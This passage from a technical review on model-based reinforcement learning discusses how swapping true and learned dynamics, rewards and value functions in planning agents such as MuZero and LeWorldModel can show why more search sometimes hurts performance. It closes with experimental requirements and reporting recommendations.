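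In this invented example, an agent in a corridor enters a room, takes one more action, and the episode ends. The room is a kitchen, but the learned model predicts a storeroom. Pressing a button earns a reward of 1 in either room, and waiting earns 0. Opening the cupboard earns 5 in the storeroom and 0 in the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, the values from the corridor are as follows.

| What the policy does in the room | True dynamics | Learned dynamics |
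|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Presses half the time, otherwise waits | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Presses | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Opens the cupboard | 0 | 4.5 |

The two models give the same values for the first three policies. A planner that compares only those policies chooses to press and earns the reward. If it searches more policies, including the cupboard, it chooses the cupboard and gets nothing.

This description puts the fault in the dynamics, but a model like MuZero doesn't label its hidden states with names such as "storeroom". Let h be the model's hidden state after entering. If h represents the storeroom, the rewards are right and the dynamics are wrong. But h could also represent the kitchen, in which case the dynamics are right and the reward for opening the cupboard is wrong. Both descriptions fit the same predictions for every plan from the corridor, so we can't say which part is at fault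 until the experimenter decides which real state each hidden state represents.

Grimm and colleagues prove that each non-redundant policy or function added to the test shrinks the set of equivalent models, until only the true model is left. With 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, 4 sufficiently different policies and 10 linearly independent functions are enough to identify the true model.

The value functions of a single task may never supply that variety. In a maze with one goal, the best achievable value of a square is γ^d, where d is its distance from the goal. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that such values can't show which of two equally distant squares an action leads to. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a model can be completely wrong about next states and still give the exact value of every policy. A model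 that always confused two identical rooms would be a simple example. Zhu and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions.

### Values that preserve old rewards and old behaviour

A value function combines the reward, the dynamics and the agent's later behaviour. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.9 could mean a guaranteed reward of 1 one step away, or a reward of 10 one step away that the policy collects a tenth of the time. Swapping true and learned versions of the dynamics and immediate reward does not change this value.

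van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test that shows how long old values can persist. They gave the Mountain Car task two end states, one at the top of the hill worth 4 and one at the bottom worth 2. After an agent had learned the task, they cut the reward at the top to 1 and let the agent train only near the top, where it could not turn back. They then released it into the whole environment and measured how much further training it needed before it headed for the bottom.

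An ideal planner would switch at once. At its best setting, MuZero's delay equaled 2,240 training steps of complete failure, compared with 7,300 for an agent that learns no model. The experiment does not show why MuZero was slow.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) isolated one possible cause with a simpler experiment. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, they ran the same kind of test on a small grid, with agents that store their models and values in tables. Two of the agents learned the same kind of one-step model and did equally well before the reward changed. One recalculated the values of states chosen at random from the whole grid and switched to the better goal. The other recalculated only the value of its current state. During the restricted training it never left the area around the changed reward, so its values everywhere else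 were out of date. It mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

A third agent failed because its model predicted two steps ahead from a single action. The old policy determined the second action, so its behaviour became part of the model's dynamics.

In both studies, the researchers changed the environment's reward and let the agents learn it again, so neither is a component swap. But the studies show that an agent can have an accurate reward model and still act on values that reflect an earlier reward.

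An agent's knowledge of the dynamics can also lie outside its dynamics model. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained TD-MPC2 on camera images of a cart and pole, its predictions ten steps ahead explained only 29.6% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 97.4% when it received the physical state directly. Such agents could still solve their tasks. One explanation the researchers offer is that the policy and value networks also contain predictive information, which makes up for the poor model. If so, replacing the dynamics model replaces only part of what the agent has learned about the world.

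### Planning inside a single network

Some agents have no dynamics model to replace. A recurrent network that plays Sokoban takes the screen as input and outputs a move, but is not trained to predict the next screen. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite research that describes planning inside such a network. They also mention networks whose architecture imitates planning and which do well on combinatorial puzzles, although their training includes no explicit model. If these networks predict and score outcomes internally, an experimenter would first have to find where that happens. The same activations might also represent both the predicted outcome and how good it is.

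Letcher and colleagues offer a way to infer dynamics from the outside when an agent has learned values for several goals. If the agent's values are consistent, then for each goal g

Q(s, a, g) = the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where P is the probability of each next state. Their method, *P-learning*, treats P as the unknown and adjusts it until the equations hold. Each goal adds an equation, and two squares at the same distance from one goal will usually be at different distances from another. On three versions of a four-room maze, the method recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with 1 goal when moves were certain, and with 4 and 20 goals as more chance entered.

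The method assumes that the rewards are known and takes the values from the agent, so a mistaken reward inside the agent would show up as mistaken dynamics. The recovered model is also only a model that fits the values, and the network may choose its moves without using anything like it.

### Translating between hidden and real states

When an agent does have a separate predictor, an experimenter can replace its predictions with real outcomes encoded into the agent's hidden space, as in the exact-prediction runs with LeWorldModel. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a fixed set of 300 plans from each of 64 starting points per task. With LeWorldModel's own predictions, the rank correlation between a plan's goal cost and its real distance from the goal was 0.464 on Reacher and 0.193 on PushT. With encoded real outcomes, it was 0.975 and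 0.631. On Cube, the correlation was near zero in both cases, so better prediction alone would not have produced a useful ranking there.

As in those runs, the encoder's mistakes still count as faults in the cost. With a recurrent model such as DreamerV3, which updates a running memory, the swap also supplies all the real images along the way, so it corrects both the agent's estimate of its current situation and its predictions.

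The opposite translation decodes a predicted hidden state into physical quantities, so that a true reward formula can score it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a network to do this for LeWorldModel and scored plans by the decoded distance from the goal. The planner earned more reward than with the original cost function. However, the new cost function summed the distance over the whole plan, while the original scored only the end, so the gain does not come from decoding alone.

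Decoding works only if the hidden state contains what the reward depends on. When the researchers gave LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 one image at a time instead of three, the error in decoded velocity rose to about 130% of the error from a control network trained on shuffled answers. A speed reward computed from those states would be meaningless. The decoder also has to work on predicted states, and accuracy on encodings of real images does not guarantee that, as with the learned costs described earlier.

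### Retraining the value function

After a swap, an experimenter can train a new value function with the true dynamics and reward. This assumes the training reaches every state where the planner will use the value function. In the grid experiments, updating values across the whole grid was enough for an agent that stored them in a table, but Wan and colleagues could not get a neural-network version to adapt as well.

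The experimenter also has to choose which policy the new values are for. Values for the old policy assume that the agent will keep acting as it did, while values for the best policy under the true reward produce a different agent from the one that failed. If the agent then recovers, the old value function could have contributed to the failure, but the new one may also have compensated for faults in other parts of the agent.

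### Adding errors to a planner with true parts

An experimenter can build a planner from true parts and damage one of them by a measured amount, instead of taking a learned agent apart. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a cart-and-pole planner that compared 50 random action sequences in the exact simulator and scored them by their distance from the upright position. They added random noise at 15 levels, up to half the typical scale of each physical quantity, and ran each level three times.

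One version had noise in the predicted states, and another had it in the encoder. Noisy predictions lowered the reward, yet a decoder could still recover the physical state perfectly from the planner's representation, so checking the representation alone would have missed the fault. With a noisy encoder and exact dynamics, rolled-out predictions no longer matched later encodings, but the reward could stay high.

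The researchers added the errors themselves, so the cause of each drop is certain, but the added errors may not resemble those of a trained model. Random noise is a mild test in one respect, because Song and Lee's experiments suggest that planners mainly exploit errors that stay in the same place. The researchers also tested only one search budget, so the results don't show whether more search would have made the damage worse. They damaged one part at a time and left the goal cost intact. Adding errors to the goal cost, both alone and together with noisy dynamics, would fill all four cells of the design.

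### Correcting part of a prediction

Min and colleagues corrected one aspect of a model's predictions at a time. They took 300 plans from the same starting point and split the predicted outcomes into their average, called the *centre*, and each plan's difference from that average, called its *response*. The mean squared prediction error equals the sum of the error in the centre and the error in the responses.

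A smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. Suppose the goal is at 12 on a line, and two plans actually end at 10 and 12, but the model predicts 3 and 1, so the planner wrongly prefers the first plan. Correcting the centre changes the predictions to 12 and 10, which reduces the mean squared error from 85 to 4 but still ranks the wrong plan first. Correcting the responses instead changes the predictions to 1 and 3, which ranks the right plan first even though the error is still 81.

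The same thing happened in real models. Across 16 combinations of four world models and four tasks, with 256 starting points per task, the centre had a larger error than the responses in 14. In six of those, correcting the responses improved the ranking and the top 30 plans more than correcting the centre, although it left more error. A separate experiment with LeWorldModel executed the average of the selected plans and gave the opposite result on PushT and Reacher, so neither correction is better everywhere.

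Correcting the responses changes both their size and their pattern, so the researchers tested the two changes separately. The *amplitude* replacement rescaled the predicted responses to the true overall size. The *shape* replacement used the true responses, rescaled to the predicted overall size. The shape replacement gave the better ranking and the better top 30 in all 12 combinations outside Cube. On Cube, no model showed a clear advantage on both measures.

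This suggests that the models' main error was in the pattern of differences between the plans' outcomes, not in how widely the outcomes were spread. But the comparison was uneven, because the amplitude replacement received one true number for each starting point, while the shape replacement received a true pattern covering all 300 plans. Both replacements also depended on the learned encoder and used a fixed set of plans, so they don't show how a full search would have responded.

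### A reward module is not an agent's goal

A reward module is a function that scores a state or an action. The goal that matters for an agent's behaviour is the outcome its choices lead towards, which depends partly on its value function and policy prior.

For example, suppose an agent is 20 steps from each of two exits. Its learned reward module assigns 4 to the left exit and 2 to the right one, but the left exit's true reward is 1. The agent plans three steps ahead using exact dynamics, a discount factor γ of 0.97, and a value function learned from the module's scores. The left exit contributes 0.97¹⁹ × 4 = 2.24 to a plan's score and the right exit contributes 1.12, so the agent goes left.

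An experimenter now installs the true reward. Neither exit is within three steps, so the old and new reward modules both give zero at every step of every plan. The scores are still 2.24 and 1.12, and the agent still goes left, although under the true reward the left exit is worth only 0.56 from where it stands. The faulty module caused the failure during training, and its effect remains in the value function. Because the swap brings no improvement, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the reward was never the problem.

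The module might also have been accurate all along, and the agent's wrong aim might have come from an earlier task or from its early habits. Testing the module on real outcomes would then correctly show that it was accurate, but the agent would still go left. Plans long enough to reach the exits would help, because real rewards would replace the old values. Even then, a policy prior that strongly favoured the left could keep a small search from exploring moves to the right.

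The distinction matters less for an agent like LeWorldModel, which plans without a value function or a policy prior, so replacing its goal cost directly changes the aim of every search. He and colleagues made MuZero more like this by using random rollouts instead of its value function and a uniform prior instead of its learned one. This removes both the aims and the skill stored in those two parts, so the resulting planner may fail for reasons that did not affect the original agent.

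## What a full experiment requires and what published ones have reported

Even when an agent's parts separate cleanly, swapping one can easily change something else. Most of the requirements below guard against that. The others ensure that the experiment can detect a decline in performance with more search and identify which part causes it.

### Copying the world exactly

To plan with true dynamics, the planner has to try thousands of action sequences from the agent's current state without moving the agent. The experimenter saves the simulator's state, runs one candidate sequence, records the outcome, and restores the saved state before running the next. If the restored state differs from the saved one, the candidates start from different states and the "true" dynamics contain errors.

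A simulator's state may include more than positions and velocities. PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, runs on the physics engine Pymunk, which carries information about contacts between objects from one step to the next. Restoring the objects' positions and velocities does not restore that information, so the same push can have a different result afterward.

Two teams ran into this problem. *IMWM* changed a setting so that contact information no longer persisted. This changed the task enough that its ordinary agent, which used learned prediction, dropped from 94% to 30% success. The paper left PushT out of its exact-dynamics results.

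In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, Zunzhi You's team kept the physics and replayed the episode so far before every candidate, which made the search slower. After 100 actions, a candidate of 25 actions takes 125 simulator steps, so a plan with 9,000 candidates takes about 1.1 million steps, compared with 225,000 without the replays.

Replay works only if the same actions always have the same result. Alrasheed and colleagues checked their robot-arm simulator by replaying actions from a saved state. The PushT failure suggests also checking that the agent with learned parts scores the same before and after the experimenter prepares the simulator for copying. Nobody can return a physical robot and its surroundings to an earlier instant, so exact-dynamics tests need a simulator or a game.

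### Hidden facts and impossible states

A copied simulator can give the planner facts that the agent cannot see, as it did in Ms. Pacman and ALFWorld.

You's team removed one such advantage by setting all velocities to zero at the start of each test. Their agent makes its first plan from a single image, which shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, whereas a copied simulator includes the speeds. The team said it did this to prevent drift that the agent could not foresee, but the change also meant that exact prediction no longer had extra information about speed for the first plan.

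If hidden facts are central to the task, the experimenter can give the agent the true rules but not the true state. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that see only part of their world, a setting described mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A language model writes programs for how the hidden state changes, what the agent sees, what reward it receives and how an episode begins. The agent keeps a set of guesses about the hidden state, updates each guess after every action, and gives more weight to those that fit what it sees. For the true-model runs, the researchers replaced the generated programs with correct ones but left the state hidden, so the agent still had to infer it.

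The true reward has to give a sensible score to every state the learned dynamics generate during planning. Otherwise, J(learned, true, n) reflects both errors in the dynamics and bad scores for unfamiliar states. Pandya's distance formula for block positions met this requirement, but the exact scoring rule in Talvitie's Shooter did not.

Alrasheed and colleagues used different scores with their world models and with the simulator, so replacing the dynamics also changed the score. Their world models predict image features, which the planner compares with the target's features by the angle between them. In the simulator, the planner instead measures how far the hand, gripper and objects are from their target values. Encoding the simulator's images and keeping the original score would have isolated the dynamics, as in You's experiment.

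### The same search at every budget

Every cell should use the same planner settings, starting situations and random seeds. Wang's benchmark instead tuned its planners separately. You's team used the same 100 problems and the same planner seed for exact and learned prediction. They also made the simulator run all 25 actions of every candidate, even when the agent passed through the goal, because the learned predictor's rollouts have a fixed length. Stopping at the goal would have given exact prediction another advantage besides its accuracy.

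Sharing a seed across cells gives them all the same first batch of candidates, but the cells then select different elites and search in different places. Averaging over several seeds per problem reduces the effect of luck more than sharing one seed does.

A second baseline can measure the effect of an incidental difference in procedure. Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a robot policy, which raised success from 65% to 77%. But the chosen sequence supplied two actions in a row, whereas the policy alone had drawn each action separately. The researchers also tested the policy alone with two actions taken from each sequence. It succeeded 63.8% of the time, so this difference did not explain the gain.

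The cells also need the same range of search budgets, extending past the peak in performance. In Hamrick's unfamiliar mazes, search with the simulator began to hurt performance only at 3,125 simulations. If the test had stopped at 625, exact dynamics would have seemed to remove the decline.

Testing such a range with exact dynamics takes a lot of computation. In You's tests with goals 100 steps away, the agent may take 200 steps and make eight plans, so one problem needs up to 72,000 candidate runs at the usual budget and 288,000 at four times that budget. You's team varied the budget only with learned prediction. The full design is most practical on small tasks with fast simulators.

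### A reference with true parts

Without a condition that combines the true dynamics with the true reward, failures caused by a weak planner can be blamed on the learned model. In Alrasheed's experiment, the planner often failed on targets twenty steps away when it used the learned model, but it did hardly better with the simulator and the true distance to the target.

Three of the sixteen tasks were not in the learned model's training data. On those three, the planner's success rate with the simulator fell from 70% to 10% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away, compared with 97% to 48% on the other thirteen. The simulator does not depend on training data, so the three tasks must be harder for this planner. If a learned model also does worse on them, poor generalisation may be only part of the reason.

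The main problem was that the planner looked only five steps ahead. On eight of the tasks, Alrasheed and colleagues extended its rollouts to twenty steps and cut the number of candidates per round from 100 to 25, which kept the total number of predicted steps the same. Success rose from 3.8% to 46.3% with the simulator and from 16.9% to 29.4% with learned prediction. Using 100 candidates with twenty-step rollouts raised success further, to 55.0% with the simulator and 36.9% with learned prediction, so more candidates helped in both cases, at least over this small range.

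With five-step rollouts, the simulator did worse than the learned model on these eight tasks. The change of score may explain this, but so could a prediction error that happened to help, as one seemed to on TwoRoom. Running exact dynamics with the original score would distinguish between the two explanations.

An agent can do better with learned models than with true ones, so the both-true result is not an upper limit on performance. Six et al. tested agents on Block, a puzzle in which a gripper sorts six blocks but sees only the column in front of it and the block it holds. With true models, the agent won 97% of episodes and averaged a return of 0.26. With models learned from recordings that included the hidden states, it won every episode and averaged 0.35.

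Returns on Block shrink by 2% per step, so a win after 52 steps is worth 0.35 and one after 67 steps is worth 0.26. The true-model agent won almost as often but took longer, which the researchers attribute to the time it needed to work out the hidden state. The two agents also filtered their guesses differently. So in the four-combination design, the effect of learned parts can be negative even when the experiment has no mistakes. The researchers therefore also report an agent that sees the true state and plans exactly, which does set an upper limit.

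The score in the both-true cell can also be too low to be useful. On the two larger MineSweeper boards, an agent with true models won at most 3% of games. Winning takes 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row, but the planner looked only one or two clicks ahead. It tracked 80 guesses at the mine layout, out of 1.9 million possibilities on one board and about 150 billion on the other. Every agent that had to infer the layout did badly, so the test could not distinguish good models from bad ones.

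### Keeping or retraining the value function

A study should state whether it keeps the value function and policy prior fixed or retrains them with the true dynamics or rewards. Hamrick and colleagues kept both fixed, which shows how the existing agent would act with a better model. Sims and colleagues retrained their agents with exact dynamics, so their results show what kind of agent those dynamics would produce. The value function can cause a failure in either design.

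Retraining may not make the value function accurate. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment where the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. A graph of each action's effect consists of at most three straight lines. The best policy, however, switches between the two actions so often that describing it takes

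2^(H+1) pieces, where H = 1/(1 − γ).

This is 2,048 pieces at γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. They proved that even a policy that earns 92% of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A shallow value network of moderate size will therefore be wrong in this environment, even if it learns from perfect dynamics and rewards.

Planning allows the value function to be simpler. If the planner looks k steps ahead, a value function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough, so each extra step halves the number. In a partly random environment of the same kind, a value network with 16,384 hidden units did not reach near-optimal returns after a million episodes. Dong and colleagues did reach them with a much smaller value network by planning three steps ahead with learned dynamics. They found no realistic environment in which large networks could not represent a good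 enough value function, so the problem may be uncommon in practice.

If resources allow, an experimenter should run the swap with both the old value function and a retrained one. If the decline stops only with the retrained function, the old one was probably part of the cause.

### Enough episodes for an interaction

An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines four uncertain numbers. If each cell has m independent episodes and success rates p₁ to p₄, the standard error of the interaction is

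√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / m}.

When success rates are near 50%, an interaction estimated from four cells has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points with 100 episodes per cell, 10 points with 400 and 5 points with 1,600. A single effect, meaning the difference between two cells, has a margin of about 14 points with 100 episodes per cell.

The largest interaction in You's experiment was 17 points, on Cube with goals 100 steps away. Treating its four sets of 100 results as independent gives an interval from about −2 to 36 points, which includes zero, so this result alone does not establish an interaction. The correct interval is probably narrower, because all four combinations faced the same problems, and some problems are easy or hard for all of them. You's team accounted for this in single effects by repeatedly resampling whole problems and recalculating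 the difference. They kept the outcome of every problem, so the same method would work for the interaction.

Results from the same starting point are not independent evidence. Min and colleagues compared 300 plans from each starting point, so they resampled starting points instead of plans. They also widened their confidence intervals because they made 80 comparisons, some of which would otherwise look significant by chance.

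Results also vary between training runs. You et al. trained three versions of LeWorldModel, and the path cost raised success on the longest TwoRoom problems by 67, 64 and 55 points. They tested exact prediction with only one of the three versions. Variation can be much larger when a language model writes the world model. When Six et al. sent the same request fifty times, 36% of the resulting models of Block were exactly correct.

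### What the published experiments ran

The table covers the main experiments that compared true and learned components in decision-time search. The second column lists the dynamics first, then the reward or goal cost.

| Study | Combinations | Did the reward change with the dynamics? | Search budgets | Repeats and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and colleagues | learned–learned, true–true | Yes | Wide range in both | Ten agents per task; significance of trends |
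| He and colleagues | learned–learned, true–true | Yes | Several in both | 20 or 30 agents per game |
| Wang and colleagues | learned–true, true–true | No | Varied plan length | Standard deviation over four runs |
| Jia and colleagues | All except learned–true, on fixed plans | No | Varied with learned parts | 168 tasks |
| You's team | learned–learned, true–learned, each with two costs | No | Varied with learned dynamics | 95% intervals for single effects; one planner seed |
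| *IMWM* | learned–learned, true–learned | No | Varied with learned dynamics | Means over 600 episodes per task |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | learned–learned, close to true–true | Yes | Two in both | 20 episodes per task; 95% intervals and paired tests |
| Min and colleagues | learned–learned, true–learned, on fixed plans | No | One | Intervals corrected for many comparisons |
| *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* | Learned dynamics with three costs | Dynamics stayed the same | One | 50 problems per test |
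| Six and colleagues | learned–learned, true–true | Yes | One in the main results | Ten seeds of three episodes; 95% intervals |
| Gao, Zhang and colleagues | learned–learned, true–learned | No | One | 274 tasks; main swap repeated on nine agents |
| Yano and colleagues | true–learned, true–true | Dynamics always true | Up to 8,192 answers | 1,000 repeated draws |

None of these studies ran all four combinations over a range of budgets. You et al. crossed dynamics with reward, but they used a better cost instead of the true reward and tested exact prediction at only one budget. *OPTS-TTPO* compared a true and a learned guide at five budgets, but its dynamics were always true because it searched over text. Learned dynamics with the true reward is the rarest combination in the table, probably because it needs a reward that can score imagined states.

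### Conclusions and the cells behind them

A common explanation for why more search can hurt performance is that the model's errors compound along the rollout. Guei and colleagues suggest this for MuZero's decline in two Atari games, but they tested only learned dynamics with learned rewards. Their results support the claim that performance fell in games where predictions were less accurate, but do not identify the cause.

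*IMWM* concludes that the problem lies in where the planner searches, "not how the world model predicts". Its experiment replaced the learned dynamics with exact ones but kept the learned cost, which supports only the narrower conclusion that exact prediction was not enough to solve these tasks with this cost and budget. Exact dynamics did raise success on Cube. The paper's note on scope is more careful and excludes other costs and larger budgets from the claim.

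You's team blames "the cost geometry, not the search budget" for the original cost's failures. Their crossed experiment strongly supports this on TwoRoom. On Cube, the cost is only part of the explanation, because prediction errors also caused many failures and the budget test did not include exact prediction.

Alrasheed's conclusion that the weakness "comes from the score, not from the predictor" is partly right, since the planner failed on distant targets even with exact dynamics. But longer rollouts with a similar score removed much of the failure, so the problem was using that score with a short rollout. Prediction may also matter more once the rollout is long enough. At twenty steps, planning with the simulator did 17 to 18 points better than planning with the learned model, although the difference in scores may account for some of that gap.

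Alrasheed and colleagues also say their learned model is close to ideal at selecting among a robot policy's proposals. On seven tasks, the success rate was 5.7 points higher when selecting with the simulator than with the learned model. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 12.1 points, so the difference could be zero or as large as the model's gain over the policy on the full set of tasks.

Six and colleagues attribute the limit on the larger MineSweeper boards to filtering and planning rather than to the learned models. The true-model runs show that correct models would not have been enough, but they don't establish that the learned models were correct. The example games used for learning never included a win on those boards, so both the models and the planner may need improvement.

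A conclusion is easier to check if researchers state whether a fault was enough to cause the failure or was needed for it, and at which search budgets. Min and colleagues similarly separate two kinds of evidence. They report that correcting predictions improved the ranking of fixed plans, and state separately that they could not confirm a gain when a full search used trained corrections.

### What to report

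A report on a component swap should state:

- which combinations of dynamics and reward the researchers ran, and which they could not run;
- everything that changed with the swapped part, including the reward, uncertainty penalties and access to hidden facts;
- how they copied the simulator and checked the copy;
- how the true reward scores states that never occur in the real environment;
- whether the value function and policy prior stayed the same or learned again;
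- the true return at every search budget, with search depth reported separately;
- the number of problems, planner seeds and training runs, with an interval for the interaction as well as for each effect.
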